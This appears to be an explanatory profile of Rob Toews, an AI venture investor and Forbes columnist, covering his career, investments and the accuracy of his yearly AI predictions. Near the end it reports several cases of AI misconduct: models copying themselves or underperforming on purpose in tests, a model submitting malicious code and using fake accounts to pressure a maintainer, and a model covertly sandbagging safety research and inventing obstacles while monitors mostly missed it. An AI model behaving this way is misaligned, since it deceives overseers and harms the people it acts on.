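# Rob Toews: venture investor at Radical Ventures and AI columnist at Forbes

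## From law and business school to AI investing

Rob Toews is a partner at Radical Ventures, a Toronto venture capital firm that invests only in artificial intelligence, and has written a column about AI for the business magazine Forbes since 2019. Readers are most likely to know him from the column, especially the ten predictions for the coming year that he publishes each December and grades a year later. He previously worked in management consulting, earned law and business degrees, spent a short time in the Obama White House, and worked for a few years at a company that builds self-driving taxis.

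Nearly everything public about Toews's path into AI investing comes from him or from organisations with a reason to present him well. The fullest account is *Predicting AI*, a mid-2026 podcast interview from Hg, a private equity firm that invests in software companies. *Rob Toews*, the biography on his employer Radical Ventures' website, is shorter and in one place more modest. The accounts agree on the outline and differ on some titles and dates.

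### Stanford, Bain and Harvard

Toews earned his first degree at Stanford and then joined the San Francisco office of Bain & Company, a large management consulting firm that advises companies on decisions such as which markets to enter and where to cut costs. NFX's *Rob Toews*, a profile in an online directory of investors, lists his titles at Bain as associate consultant and senior associate consultant, both junior positions.

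He went on to Harvard for a JD-MBA, a joint programme that leads to degrees in law and business. According to Radical Ventures, he was a member of Phi Beta Kappa, an academic honour society, at Stanford and received his law degree magna cum laude. Toews told Hg that he became absorbed in AI during graduate school, starting with self-driving cars.

None of the profiles lists a job as a lawyer, engineer or researcher. Toews writes about the technology of AI as well as the business, but his experience in the field comes from strategy and investment roles rather than from building AI.

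### The White House in 2015

In 2015 Toews had what he calls a "brief stint" in the White House, working on policy for autonomous vehicles and AI. NFX places him at the National Economic Council, which coordinates the president's economic policy. Jon Wulkan, the host of the Hg podcast, introduces him as an "advisor" to the Obama White House, but Toews calls himself a "staffer", as does his Radical biography, and NFX lists him as both "staffer" and "fellow". "Staffer" is a better word than "advisor", which suggests that the White House consulted him for established expertise. At the time he had a few years of consulting behind him and a new interest in self-driving cars.

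He remembers that the government was only starting to think about either subject at the time. That seems right, since the administration published its main guidance on automated vehicles and its main report on AI in the autumn of 2016.

When Wulkan asked what the experience had taught him as an investor, Toews said that AI is too powerful to stay out of politics and that policymakers' approach will do much to decide how the technology develops. He said that anyone building a company "can't afford to just be a technologist" and has to think about regulation too. As an example, he cited a White House export order from a few days earlier that, by his account, had essentially forced the AI company Anthropic to take its latest model off the market.

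Few people in the industry would have disputed this view by 2026. It would have been more unusual in 2015, when Toews says he already held it, but an interview eleven years later is weak evidence of what he thought then.

### Zoox, and why self-driving cars mattered to AI

Toews joined Zoox in 2017. In May of that year, its founders, Tim Kentley-Klay and Jesse Levinson, explained their plan in a talk at Stanford, recorded as Stanford eCorner's *Self-Driving Cars for Everyone* (2017). They described a "not-too-distant future" in which passengers get in, say where they want to go and do nothing else. Zoox would run a fleet of electric vehicles, and owning a car might become pointless. The plan was expensive even by the standards of the field because Zoox meant to design the vehicle from the ground up as well as write its driving software.

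Toews entered the crowded self-driving car field in 2017, as the number of companies with permits to test the cars on California's roads was climbing steeply. Driverless Future's *Monitoring the self-driving car innovation process* used the state's list of permit holders, which companies must join before testing, as a rough gauge of activity. The number had risen slowly from 2014 to the third quarter of 2016, and its growth slowed again in the first half of 2018.

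AI researchers had good reason to be interested in cars. A self-driving car has to use data from cameras and other sensors to identify what is around it, such as a cyclist or a parked van. It then has to predict what each of those things will do next, choose a path, and steer, many times a second. The first step is a problem in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, where neural networks had made their most striking gains in the years after 2012. Car makers and technology companies were ready to pay heavily for further gains. Levinson himself had come to the industry from university research. According to the Computer History Museum's *Jesse Levinson*, he had taken a doctorate in computer science at Stanford and written algorithms for the university's car in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a US defence agency's contest for driverless vehicles. Stanford's entry won $1 million.

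Toews calls this period the "pre-language-model era". Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Toews says hardly anyone grasped its power until Google's BERT model in 2018, and that nobody was "even thinking about language models" until OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. He also says that "all the leading figures in AI" were working on self-driving cars, and names Andrej Karpathy, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li.

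This is a fair description of where the commercial excitement lay, but it is an exaggeration if taken literally. Karpathy did lead the AI work on Tesla's Autopilot, and Ng had been in charge of AI at the Chinese company Baidu, including its self-driving project. But Li is known for her work on computer vision in general, and in 2017 she was chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business. DeepMind's researchers, whose program had beaten a world champion at Go the year before, were not working on cars. Researchers in speech recognition and translation had used simpler language models for decades.

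He also says that self-driving was the first commercial area where anyone "invented and applied" synthetic data and simulation. Synthetic data is training material that a computer generates rather than material recorded in the world. A child running out from between two parked cars is rare on real roads and dangerous to stage, but engineers can simulate the scene ten thousand times with small variations. Self-driving companies were early and heavy users of the method, which has since spread widely through AI, but they did not invent it. Aircraft makers had relied on simulation long before, and statisticians were already writing about synthetic data in the 1990s.

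Toews's role at Zoox is less well documented than the company's history. He worked on strategy, which in a young company usually covers questions such as where to launch first, whom to work with and how to explain the plan to investors. He told Hg that he "led the strategy team", and SALT's conference biography, *Rob Toews*, makes the same claim. Radical Ventures writes that he "helped lead" it, as does HumanX's *Rob Toews*, a biography for a 2027 conference. NFX lists only "Strategy", and Joshi (2022), in *Investing in AI startups, Large Language Models, Robotics, Future of Generative AI*, mentions "an operational role". "Helped lead" is the most reliable version because it appears in his own firm's biography of him, and a firm has little reason to understate a partner's record.

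At Zoox, Toews learned how fast the technology was advancing. He told Hg that progress from month to month was "so incredible" even then and has only accelerated since. He thinks people who hear this from outside don't absorb it the way insiders do.

Zoox's history fits that lesson only in part. Amazon bought the company in 2020 for $1.3 billion. In December 2025, more than eight years after the founders' talk at Stanford, Gerut (2025) reported in *Zoox's road to revenue begins to materialize* that its vehicles, which have no steering wheel, were carrying passengers free of charge in parts of Las Vegas, with a waiting list in San Francisco. They had just passed a million autonomous miles. Levinson did not expect revenue that would matter to Amazon for at least several more years. Since then, Zoox has formed a partnership with Uber, and in 2026 its chief executive, Aicha Evans, told the podcast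 Masters of Scale that the robotaxis had passed two million driverless miles on public roads. Still, the business took most of a decade to reach its first riders, even though the software could improve every month. Toews draws a lesson from the software's improvement but, at least in this interview, not from the slow progress of the business.

Wulkan asked Toews whether he would have predicted, in 2017, that powerful general-purpose models would arrive before fully autonomous vehicles. "No, definitely not," Toews said, and he doubted anyone who claimed otherwise.

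### How a venture capital firm works

After Zoox he moved into venture capital, where he has worked ever since. A venture capital firm raises a fund from outside investors, known as limited partners, most of which are large institutions. When Radical launched a $350 million fund in 2019, PSP Investments (2019), a Canadian public pension manager, named itself among the main backers, together with the Canada Pension Plan's investment board, TD Bank and a private company called Wittington Investments. The firm uses the fund to buy shares in young private companies, which raise money in rounds, usually a seed round followed by Series A, B, C and so on. It makes its profit years later, if another company buys the start-up or the start-up lists on a stock exchange. Many investments return little or nothing, so the fund's profit depends on a few large successes. The firm charges an annual fee, commonly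 around 2% of the fund, to pay for salaries and offices. The partners can earn more from carried interest, a share of the fund's gains, commonly around 20%, which they receive once the limited partners have their money back. If a $100 million fund eventually returns $300 million, the gain is $200 million and the partners divide about $40 million. These are customary figures, as firms seldom publish their own. A partner therefore has a personal stake in the rising value of each portfolio company, meaning each company in which the firm holds shares. A firm that leads a round often also gets a seat on the company's board. A board director votes on the largest decisions, such as hiring or dismissing the chief executive, raising more money or selling the company, sees confidential plans and accounts, and owes a legal duty to the company. A board observer attends the meetings and hears most of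 the same information, but has no vote.

### Highland Capital Partners

Toews's first investing job was at Highland Capital Partners. Robin.ly, which interviewed him while he worked there, describes Highland as a Boston firm that had been in the Bay Area for more than twenty years and backed six to eight companies a year. He was a principal, a rank below partner, and Radical Ventures says he led Highland's AI investing.

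Sources disagree on when Toews started in venture capital. He told Hg that he was at Zoox from 2017 to 2020, but also that he had been a venture capitalist for "the past eight years or so", which, counting back from 2026, means since about 2018. NFX lists him at Highland from 2019 to 2021. Highland led a $43 million round for Domino Data Lab, one of his investments. Domino Data Lab (2020) announced the round on 10 June 2020 and did not list Highland among its existing investors. If Toews worked on that deal, he had left Zoox by the spring of 2020 at the latest. A move in 2019 fits most of the evidence but is not certain. The date has some bearing on his Forbes column, which began in 2019, because he wrote the first pieces either as an employee of a self-driving car company or as an investor in AI start-ups.

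Radical Ventures lists four companies that he backed at Highland. One of them, Domino, makes software that large companies use to build, run and track their AI models. It raised another $100 million in October 2021, and MergerLinks (2021) lists Highland among the investors again. Domino remains a separate company. Domino Data Lab's *Domino Appoints Thomas Robinson CEO to Lead Company into AI Solutions Era* (2026) announced its new chief executive that August.

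Eko makes a digital stethoscope with algorithms that check for signs of heart disease. Highland and Questa Capital led Eko's $65 million round in November 2020. Highland invested again in June 2024, when Eko raised $41 million, according to *Eko Health Raises $41 Million* (2024), a notice from WilmerHale, the law firm that advised Eko. NFX also lists the 2024 round on Toews's profile, although he had left Highland three years earlier.

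Idelic, in Pittsburgh, sells software that helps trucking fleets reduce accidents and therefore insurance costs. Highland led its $20 million round in March 2021. The fourth company, StackRox, made security software. The Radical biography lists it as sold to the software company Red Hat and lists no sale for the other three.

The announcements of these deals featured other people at Highland. Mercom Capital's *Eko Health Raises $65 Million for Digital Stethoscope* reported that Corey Mulloy, a general partner, took Highland's seat on Eko's board, and Mulloy also spoke for the firm in Domino's announcement. FreightWaves' *Idelic raises $20M to expand driver analytics solution* reported that another general partner, Craig Driscoll, took the seat at Idelic. This is normal, since principals typically find companies, study them and argue for them inside the firm, while partners make the final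 decision and sit on the boards. So "backed", in Toews's biography, probably means that he did much of the work on these investments but didn't sit on the companies' boards. He got board seats after September 2021, when Radical hired him as its first partner in the Bay Area.

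## Partner at Radical Ventures

Radical Ventures came out of Toronto's AI research community. Hemmadi (2023), in *Radical's Jordan Jacobs on investing in AI before its breakout moment*, dates the firm to June 2017, when Jordan Jacobs and Tomi Poutanen started a small seed fund. They also ran an AI company, Layer 6, and earlier that year had helped launch the Vector Institute, a Toronto centre for AI research. According to the University of Toronto, they devised the institute with Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks did much to make today's AI possible. Jacobs, in *Radical Ventures expands leadership team, adds first Investment Partner* (2021), writes that the plan was for Vector to attract researchers to the city and for Radical to fund companies based on their research.

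Investing was a sideline at first. Jacobs and Poutanen sold Layer 6 to TD Bank in January 2018, and Jacobs worked there as chief AI officer until May 2019, when he left to invest full time from the new $350 million fund. He told Hemmadi that AI would replace all existing software, because ordinary software stays the same until the next version while AI keeps improving. He also said that 35% to 40% of Radical's companies have "huge upside", compared with the 10% or 20% that a fund might otherwise expect. He was raising a $550 million fund at the time, and venture firms seldom publish the figures needed to check such a claim.

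Radical's best-known investment is Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses. Jacobs says the firm worked with Cohere's founders for six months before they registered the company, and Toews joined Radical after that.

In mid-2026 Toews told Hg that Radical had about 40 staff in San Francisco, Toronto, New York and London, and managed about $3 billion. He named Hinton and Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer vision researcher, as partners. Li joined in February 2023, and Toews elsewhere calls her a "scientific partner", which suggests that she advises on research rather than running investments day to day. Toews also said that Hinton won the Nobel Prize for "inventing deep learning", which gives him too much credit. Hinton shared the 2024 physics prize with John Hopfield for foundational work on neural networks, and many people developed deep learning.

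The firm has since become much larger. On 15 September 2026 it announced the Radical Breakouts Fund, with a first close of "well over" US$1 billion, according to BetaKit's *Radical Ventures launches Canada's largest VC fund with $1-billion USD first close* (2026). At a first close, a firm has enough promised money to start investing while it raises more. The backers include several of Canada's largest pension funds and banks. In its announcement, Radical Ventures (2026) called this the largest venture capital fund in Canadian history, but that depends on money it has yet to raise. BetaKit put the first close roughly level with a 2021 fund from Georgian, another Canadian firm.

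According to BNN Bloomberg's *Investor Outlook* (2026), the new fund will back 12 companies that might one day be worth a trillion dollars. Even a $1 billion fund would average more than $80 million per company. NFX lists Toews's usual investment as about $10 million, so the fund is a different kind of business from the early-stage work he has mostly done.

### Why Radical hired him

Jacobs said Radical hired Toews in September 2021 because someone in Silicon Valley could help convince AI leaders there that Toronto, and Radical in particular, was among the best in the field. Jacobs said the firm also wanted more senior people because it had invested most of its current fund and would soon be raising another (Balakrishnan, 2021, *Radical Ventures expands to San Francisco with new partner*).

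Jacobs also gave a more specific reason. He expected the intersection of climate science and AI to be a big part of Radical's investing, and he thought Toews had shown that he understood it well. Toews later made such investments, notably in Muon Space, whose satellites watch for wildfires, and Emerald AI, which deals with electricity. But most of his investments have little to do with climate.

### His investments

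Toews told Hg that Radical thinks of the AI industry as a stack of layers and invests in each. From the bottom up, the layers are energy, chips, models, the software infrastructure that developers build with, and the applications that customers use. The table groups his main investments by these layers, plus biology, robotics and space.

| Area | Company | What it makes | Radical's investment | Toews's role, from NFX |
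|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Emerald AI | Software that cuts data centres' power use when the grid is strained | 2024 | Director |
| Energy | Crusoe | Data centres for AI, and power for them | October 2025 | Investor |
| Chips | Ricursive Intelligence | AI that helps design chips | Date unclear | Investor |
| Models | Twelve Labs | Models that search and describe video | March 2022 | Director |
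| Models | Reka | Models that handle text, images, video and sound | 2023 | Director |
| Software infrastructure | Delphina | Software that automates data science | By December 2023 | None listed |
| Software infrastructure | DatologyAI | Software that selects training data for AI models | By March 2024 | Observer |
| Applications | Hebbia | Search and analysis of companies' documents | By January 2024 | Investor |
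| Applications | Writer | AI agents for large companies | By November 2024 | Director |
| Applications | Yutori | Agents that carry out tasks on the web | By March 2025 | Director |
| Biology | Unlearn | Forecasts of how patients in drug trials would fare | By April 2022 | None listed |
| Biology | Nabla Bio | AI-designed antibodies | May 2024 | Director |
| Robotics | Generalist | AI models that control robots | Date unclear | Director |
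| Space | Muon Space | Satellites that monitor the Earth | By August 2022 | Director |

Most of the dates come from posts by Radical Ventures, and the dates for Writer and Yutori come from NFX. "By" before a date means that the investment may have been made earlier.

The board roles are less certain. NFX lists Toews's old jobs at Bain and the White House as current, so it is poor evidence that he still holds any particular board seat. It also gives Emerald AI's July 2025 round as $34 million, but the company announced $24.5 million. Zonebourse, a French financial site, also lists him as a director of Twelve Labs and Muon Space, and adds Birch Technologies, which applies language AI to healthcare. But it too is an investor directory, not an announcement by the companies. The safest reading is that he has sat on the boards of several of these companies, probably most of those marked "director".

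Radical Ventures credits him with leading its investments in Datology, Delphina, Hebbia, Muon Space, Reka, Twelve Labs, Unlearn and Laredo Labs, a maker of coding tools. A partner can lead a firm's investment without the firm leading the round, which means negotiating the terms and usually putting in the most money. Radical did lead Nabla Bio's Series A in May 2024.

Unlearn is an example of how different these companies are from chatbot makers. To test a drug, researchers normally give it to one group of patients and a placebo to another. Unlearn trains a model on records from past trials, then uses it to forecast how each new patient would have done on the placebo. In the company's main method, statisticians use these forecasts, or "digital twins," to correct for differences between patients, so they need fewer people on the placebo to detect whether the drug works. Jacobs told Hemmadi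 that digital twins replace the placebo group, but in practice this method only makes it smaller. A smaller trial can save a drug company a lot of money and time.

### Emerald AI

Toews's role is easiest to trace in Radical's investment in Emerald AI. The company's founder, Varun Sivaram, is a physicist who was chief strategy officer of the Danish energy company Ørsted and worked on climate policy in the Biden administration. Radical Ventures' *Emerald AI* dates the firm's investment to 2024, the year Sivaram started the company. Toews writes in *Reimagining Data Centers as Energy Assets* (2025) that Emerald spent months in "incubation" at Radical, which usually means a venture firm helps a founder shape the idea and hire the first staff.

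The company is trying to shorten the wait for grid connections. A utility needs enough power stations and lines for its busiest hours, such as a hot afternoon when everyone's air conditioning is on. It normally assumes that a new data centre will draw full power at those times too. If the grid can't carry the extra load, the data centre waits for the utility to build more, even if the grid has plenty of room the rest of the year. At its launch, Emerald AI (2025) put the wait at seven to ten years or more in some places. Sivaram writes in *Turning AI's Biggest Liability Into an Energy Asset* (2026) that Britain's queue for connections tripled in a year, from 41 to 125 gigawatts.

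Emerald's software, Emerald Conductor, makes data centres use less power in those few hours. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Each computing job has a label for how much it may slow down over three to six hours: not at all, or by up to 10%, 25% or 50%. When the grid is short of power, the software can run chips at a lower power limit, pause a job after saving its progress, or give it fewer chips. A simulator predicts how much power each option would save and how much it would slow the work, and the software picks a combination that meets the utility's target without exceeding any job's limit.

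The team tested this in May 2025 on 256 Nvidia chips in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix. On two days, the cluster cut its power by 25% for three hours during peak demand, as the local utilities had specified. Across 33 experiments and 212 jobs, no job slowed by more than its label allowed.

This is good evidence that the controls work on a small scale, but weaker evidence that they would work across a whole data centre. Staff of Emerald and its partners, including Nvidia, an investor in Emerald, wrote the paper. They measured each job's behaviour in advance and chose the mix of jobs and the labels with their industry partners. The mix matters a lot. In one of the four mixes they used, 14 of the 32 machines ran jobs that could not slow down. If every machine draws about the same power, the other 18 have to cut theirs by about 44% to bring the total down by a quarter. A data centre that mostly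 answers live questions from chatbot users would have even less room to cut power. Emerald plans to send live work to another site where the grid is under less strain. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), by Emerald and partners including Nvidia and Britain's National Grid, reports moving work between clusters in this way. The main cluster in that study drew 130 kilowatts, about one fifteen-thousandth of the power of the two-gigawatt data centres that Toews describes to Hg.

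Toews based his case for investing on the size of the shortage, Sivaram's experience and the Phoenix result. He also cited a Duke University study of how much the existing grid could carry. According to Colangelo and colleagues, it found that the US could connect up to 100 gigawatts of new AI data centres without extensive new power stations or lines, if they could cut their power by about a quarter for up to 200 hours a year. (They call 200 hours "far less than 1% of the time", but it is about 2.3% of a year, though the electricity forgone would be only about 0.6% of the year's total.) Toews wrote "over 100 gigawatts" rather than up to 100, and valued this at more than $2 trillion of data centres. His claim that Emerald cuts power while "maintaining AI compute performance" is misleading, because many jobs in Phoenix ran slower, although they stayed within the limits on their labels.

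Investors have been enthusiastic all the same:

- **July 2025:** $24.5 million in seed funding, which Radical led and Nvidia's venture arm joined. Li invested her own money.
- **October 2025:** another $18 million, led by Radical and Lowercarbon Capital, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).
- **March 2026:** $25 million, led by Energy Impact Partners. Fortune (2026) lists Radical among the investors. Axios had put the valuation at roughly $250 million.
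- **August 2026:** a $150 million Series A at a valuation of $1.05 billion, led by Energize Capital and DCVC.

So the company's valuation roughly quadrupled in about five months, though Radical's gain is so far only on paper. The Next Web's *Emerald AI raises $150mn at a $1.05bn valuation* (2026) quoted Toews among the investors, saying that energy, not computing power, is the bottleneck for AI.

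By then Emerald had run five commercial demonstrations. It had also started a programme with Silicon Valley Power, the utility in Santa Clara, California, to give data centres more grid access if they agree to cut their power use when asked. In September Emerald founded an industry alliance with Google and Nvidia, and Anthropic also took part, according to The News International's *Google, Nvidia, Anthropic bet on smarter grids for AI's power crunch* (2026).

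The unsolved problem is mostly about contracts. An executive at Silicon Valley Power told reporters that the utility must have full control of the switch. Data centre operators don't want to give up that control, because a sudden shutdown can damage expensive machines. The Next Web noted that, as of late June, utilities and data centres had no standard binding agreement. Payments for using less power are also often too small to make up for delaying profitable work, so operators are attracted mainly by the faster connection.

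Toews's own forecasts raise another risk. He told Hg that the way people run AI in 2026 will look "egregiously resource intensive" in hindsight, and that models will become far more efficient fairly soon. Greater efficiency could ease the shortage Emerald depends on. Toews doesn't expect it to, because he thinks people will find uses for all the computing power they can get.

### Reka

Researchers from companies including Google DeepMind and Meta founded Reka to train their own models and sell them to businesses. It announced itself publicly in mid-2023 with $58 million from investors including Radical. NFX calls Toews a "founding investor". In May 2024 the data company Snowflake held talks to buy Reka for more than $1 billion, but the talks ended without a deal. In July 2025 Reka raised $110 million from investors including Nvidia and Snowflake, at a valuation above $1 billion.

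That is hardly a failure, but it shows how hard it is for a small company to train general models. Toews told Hg in 2026 that staying at the frontier is "insanely capital intensive", and that even Meta and xAI had fallen behind. A company with Reka's funds has to find customers who want something other than the most capable model, such as a cheaper one or one they can run on their own machines.

### The turn to hardware

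Toews still invests in software, but he told Hg that Radical was spending more of its time on hardware and "deep tech", meaning companies whose products depend on difficult science or engineering. He named chips, robotics, space, biology and lithography, the process of printing circuits onto silicon. He said AI speeds up research in all these fields, which gives new companies a chance against established ones. He thinks even Nvidia's position in chips and ASML's in lithography will be "up for grabs" in the coming years. He said the same of rocket launches, though he would not go as far as predicting SpaceX's demise.

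His investments in Muon Space, Generalist and Ricursive fit this account. They also carry a different kind of risk from most of his software investments. A software company can release a product and change it the next week based on how customers use it, but a satellite or a chip takes years and a great deal of money before anyone knows whether it works. Toews had seen this kind of risk firsthand at Zoox.

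## The Forbes column and the views in it

Toews had been writing for Forbes for about two years when Radical hired him. He told Hg that he began the column in 2019 and that it covers "the big picture" of AI. In a typical essay, he explains to business readers how one technology works, names some of the companies building it and says where he expects it to go. Radical publishes excerpts in its newsletter.

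### What a Forbes contributor is

Toews is a contributor, an outside writer who publishes on the Forbes website without working in its newsroom. Forbes opened its site to contributors in 2010. By 2023 it had at least 2,000 contributors and about 200 newsroom staff, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Big Business* (2023). Poynter (2013) noted that contributors were not employees, and that Forbes stated beside each article that the opinions were the writer's own.

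Contributors also get less supervision. According to another article in the Columbia Journalism Review, they "will never be vetted, monitored, and advised like paid staff writers", and a Forbes contributor quoted in it recalled that people "had no clue about the difference". The best-known embarrassment is Heather Morgan, who wrote more than fifty articles for Forbes, some of them about cryptocurrency, before her arrest on charges of conspiring to launder stolen cryptocurrency. The network still exists, and *Forbes seeks an associate editor for contributors* (Roush, 2026) advertised a job helping to run it.

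Morgan is an extreme case, and Toews's columns are nothing like hers, but readers should still treat them as one investor's essays rather than Forbes reporting.

### From proteins to brains

In October 2021, a month after joining Radical, Toews called AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, the most important achievement in AI ever. Radical Ventures dates "Language Is The Next Great Frontier In AI" to February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The column was well timed because most of his business readers, unlike researchers, did not yet know what language models could do. In July 2023 he combined the two subjects in a piece on language models for biology. That September, in "Transformers Revolutionized AI. What Will Replace Them?", he argued that the transformer would one day give way to another design, as every dominant technology does.

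Toews discussed chips in "AI's Single Point of Failure", a talk at the TED AI conference in San Francisco that Radical Ventures shared in December 2023. The single point of failure is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the world's most advanced chips. Toews exaggerated when he said that nearly all of these chips come from "a single facility", since TSMC has several advanced plants in Taiwan, but a war or blockade could cut off all the plants at once.

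Toews doubted the chip industry's leaders before the Hg interview. In his 2024 column *5 AI Predictions For The Year 2030*, he predicted that by 2030 Nvidia would be worth meaningfully less than its $2.2 trillion value at the time, and that Intel would be worth meaningfully more than it was then. So far Nvidia's value has risen instead, and by 2026 he was describing it as the most valuable company in the world. In June 2026 he added TSMC and ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, to the monopolies he thinks will break by 2030.

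In August 2025 Toews wrote about reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trying things and getting a score for the result. In *Will Reinforcement Learning Take Us To AGI?*, he argues that other methods limit a model to what people have labelled or written down, while reinforcement learning has "no such ceiling". His example is move 37 in the 2016 match in which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Experts thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant.

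It shows a machine finding something people had missed, but DeepMind trained that version of AlphaGo on human experts' games before having it play against itself, so it's a poor example of a machine learning without people. AI companies similarly train language models on human text before reinforcement learning begins. A later version of AlphaGo learned without human games, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and most of the work people want from AI has neither.

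His most recent interest is the brain. In October 2025 he wrote about start-ups building brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to machines. In *To Build Stronger AI, We Need To Better Understand The Human Brain* (2026), he argues that society spends far too little on brain research. He writes that four technology companies would spend over $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, while one of the best-funded brain research programmes, at the nonprofit Astera, has $600 million over ten years. That is ten thousand times less per year, but the ratio is for Astera alone. He also cites the US government's BRAIN Initiative, which had $680 million in 2023, its best-funded year. The AI spending is still about nine hundred times that amount.

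### The yearly predictions

Toews published his first ten predictions at the end of 2020 and has published ten more every December since. A year later, he marks each one right or wrong. He gave himself eight out of ten in *How Accurate Were Our 2023 AI Predictions?* (2023), six in *How Accurate Were Our 2024 AI Predictions?* (2024) and five in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions* (2025).

| Year | Right | Predictions he marked wrong |
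|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8 | Midjourney, an image generator company, would raise venture capital; companies would commit many billions more to US chip plants |
| 2024 | 6 | Stability AI would shut down; people would use the term "LLM" less; some AI hype would move back to crypto; a US court would rule that training AI on internet data violates copyright |
| 2025 | 5 | Meta would charge for its Llama models; web agents would go mainstream; AI speech would pass for human; robotaxis would win at least 10% of ride-hailing in five big US cities; the first real AI safety incident would occur |

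That makes 19 out of 30. The marks fall each year, but it's unclear from them whether he got worse at predicting or chose harder things to predict. For 2023 he predicted that OpenAI would release GPT-4 within a couple of months, which much of the industry expected. For 2025 he predicted several serious efforts to put data centres in space, and readers mocked him for it. By the end of the year Google had announced such a project, and Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos were pursuing the idea.

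A mark also covers only the outcome, not the reasoning. Toews was right about the trend towards data centres in space, but one of his two main reasons for it was wrong. In the excerpts that Radical Ventures published in December 2024, he wrote that space would solve the cooling problem because it is so cold that heat "would immediately and harmlessly dissipate". Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a data centre there has to radiate it, which requires very large panels.

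The larger problem is that he grades his own predictions. He told Hg that he tries to be "a somewhat hard grader", and sometimes he is. He marked his robotaxi prediction wrong even though robotaxis had passed 10% in three cities and reached 8% and 6% in two more. But vague predictions give him a lot of discretion. For 2025 he predicted "major progress" on AI systems that build better AI systems. He marked it right, citing new start-ups in the field and AI-written papers accepted by conferences, then added that no one had "gotten this to work yet". For 2024 he predicted "meaningful adoption" of an alternative to the transformer. One of his examples was AI21's Jamba, which is partly a transformer.

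The predictions that are graded can differ from the ones Toews originally made. In Radical's December 2024 excerpts, the ninth prediction for 2025 is that the payments company Klarna's claims about its use of AI would prove wildly overstated. In the grades a year later, the ninth prediction is about robotaxis, and the change isn't explained. It probably didn't help his score, since Klarna had gone back to hiring people for customer service in 2025 and he might have counted the Klarna prediction as correct. Still, the original column is a better starting point than the grades for checking his record.

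The investor Nathan Benaich also grades his own forecasts, in the yearly State of AI Report, but he publishes his rules and gives half credit for partial hits. He counts 33 full hits in 69 forecasts, or 48%. Toews's 63% over three years doesn't show that he is the better forecaster, because the two answered different questions. Todd (2026) avoided this problem in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* by comparing several groups' forecasts over the same 18 months, and found that AI experts had done better than professional-level amateur forecasters. Nobody has made such a comparison for Toews. He also gives no probabilities, so his marks can't show whether he knows which of his predictions are least likely to come true.

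Toews told Hg that policy and public perception are easier to predict than the technology itself. Yet three of the four predictions he got wrong for 2024 were about policy or perception: the copyright ruling, the term "LLM" and the hype about crypto.

### What counts as an AI safety incident

Toews uses "AI safety" narrowly, to mean the risk that AI systems will act against human interests and slip out of human control. He treats surveillance, bias and similar harms as separate problems. In December 2024, he predicted that the first real AI safety incident would come within a year. He expected something small, such as a model secretly copying itself to another server to preserve itself, or hiding its abilities in tests to avoid stricter scrutiny. He thought people would catch it before it did any real harm.

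In December 2025 he marked the prediction wrong. Toews wrote that an incident would require an AI system to form its own goals and act on them "in explicit conflict with its human users' intentions". He therefore excluded a cyberattack that Anthropic had disclosed, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude model to break into organisations, because Claude was doing what its users wanted. He still expected a real incident, writing that it "will happen eventually".

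He must have been excluding laboratory experiments, although his definition doesn't mention them. The testing organisation Apollo Research had already reported in December 2024 that several models would sometimes try to copy themselves, or do badly on purpose, in artificial situations that gave them a reason to.

Two cases from 2026 are harder to dismiss. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, described one in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). During a cybersecurity test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. It says no harm resulted.

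This meets much of the definition. The model acted in the real world and tried to manipulate a person, which is one of Toews's examples. Its users were the testers, who presumably did not want it to attack a stranger's project. A simple misunderstanding can't explain the behavior, because the attack rate did not fall when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The match is weakest on "goals of its own", because in a cybersecurity test the aim of attacking something most likely comes from the task. The model seems to have pursued the testers' goal by means they would not have approved, which is dangerous but isn't what Toews described.

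The other case fits better. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as research on making models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

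Here the model concealed what it could do, which is the first example on Toews's 2025 list, and worked against what its users wanted. There is also a stronger case that it had a goal of its own, because OpenAI found that the drop went along with ethical doubts about the work, and nobody had asked the model to act on those doubts. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The model was still in conflict with its users, even if its doubts were sometimes reasonable.

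If Toews applies his definition as he wrote it, the OpenAI case should count. He could still disagree, because OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and a side effect of training can look like a goal. The evidence is also a pattern across many tasks, and "incident" seems to imply one dramatic event, though he never said the event had to be dramatic. If the case counts, his prediction for 2025 was about a year early. He was less accurate about how easily people would catch the behaviour, since OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed it.

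### Export controls and rights for AI

Toews's strongest opinion on policy is about the Biden administration's restrictions, from 2022, on sales of advanced AI chips to China. In *10 AI Predictions For 2026*, he writes that the policy was bold and had a clear logic but "looks likely to backfire spectacularly". He argues that the controls hurt China at first but also convinced its leaders that they could not depend on American chips. He thinks China has the engineers, money and determination to build its own chip industry, which will in time take business from Nvidia.

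The argument assumes that China would not have tried as hard to make its own chips without the controls. That is doubtful, because the Chinese government set up a large national chip fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips an official aim the next year. The controls probably sped up an effort that had already begun. And if AI is advancing as quickly as Toews says, holding China back for a few years now could be worth a weaker position against it in the 2030s.

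His prediction for 2026 won't settle this, because supporters of the controls could accept it too. He predicts only that China's chip makers will be making visible, steady progress by the end of the year, and he says they will not come close to matching Nvidia's best chips.

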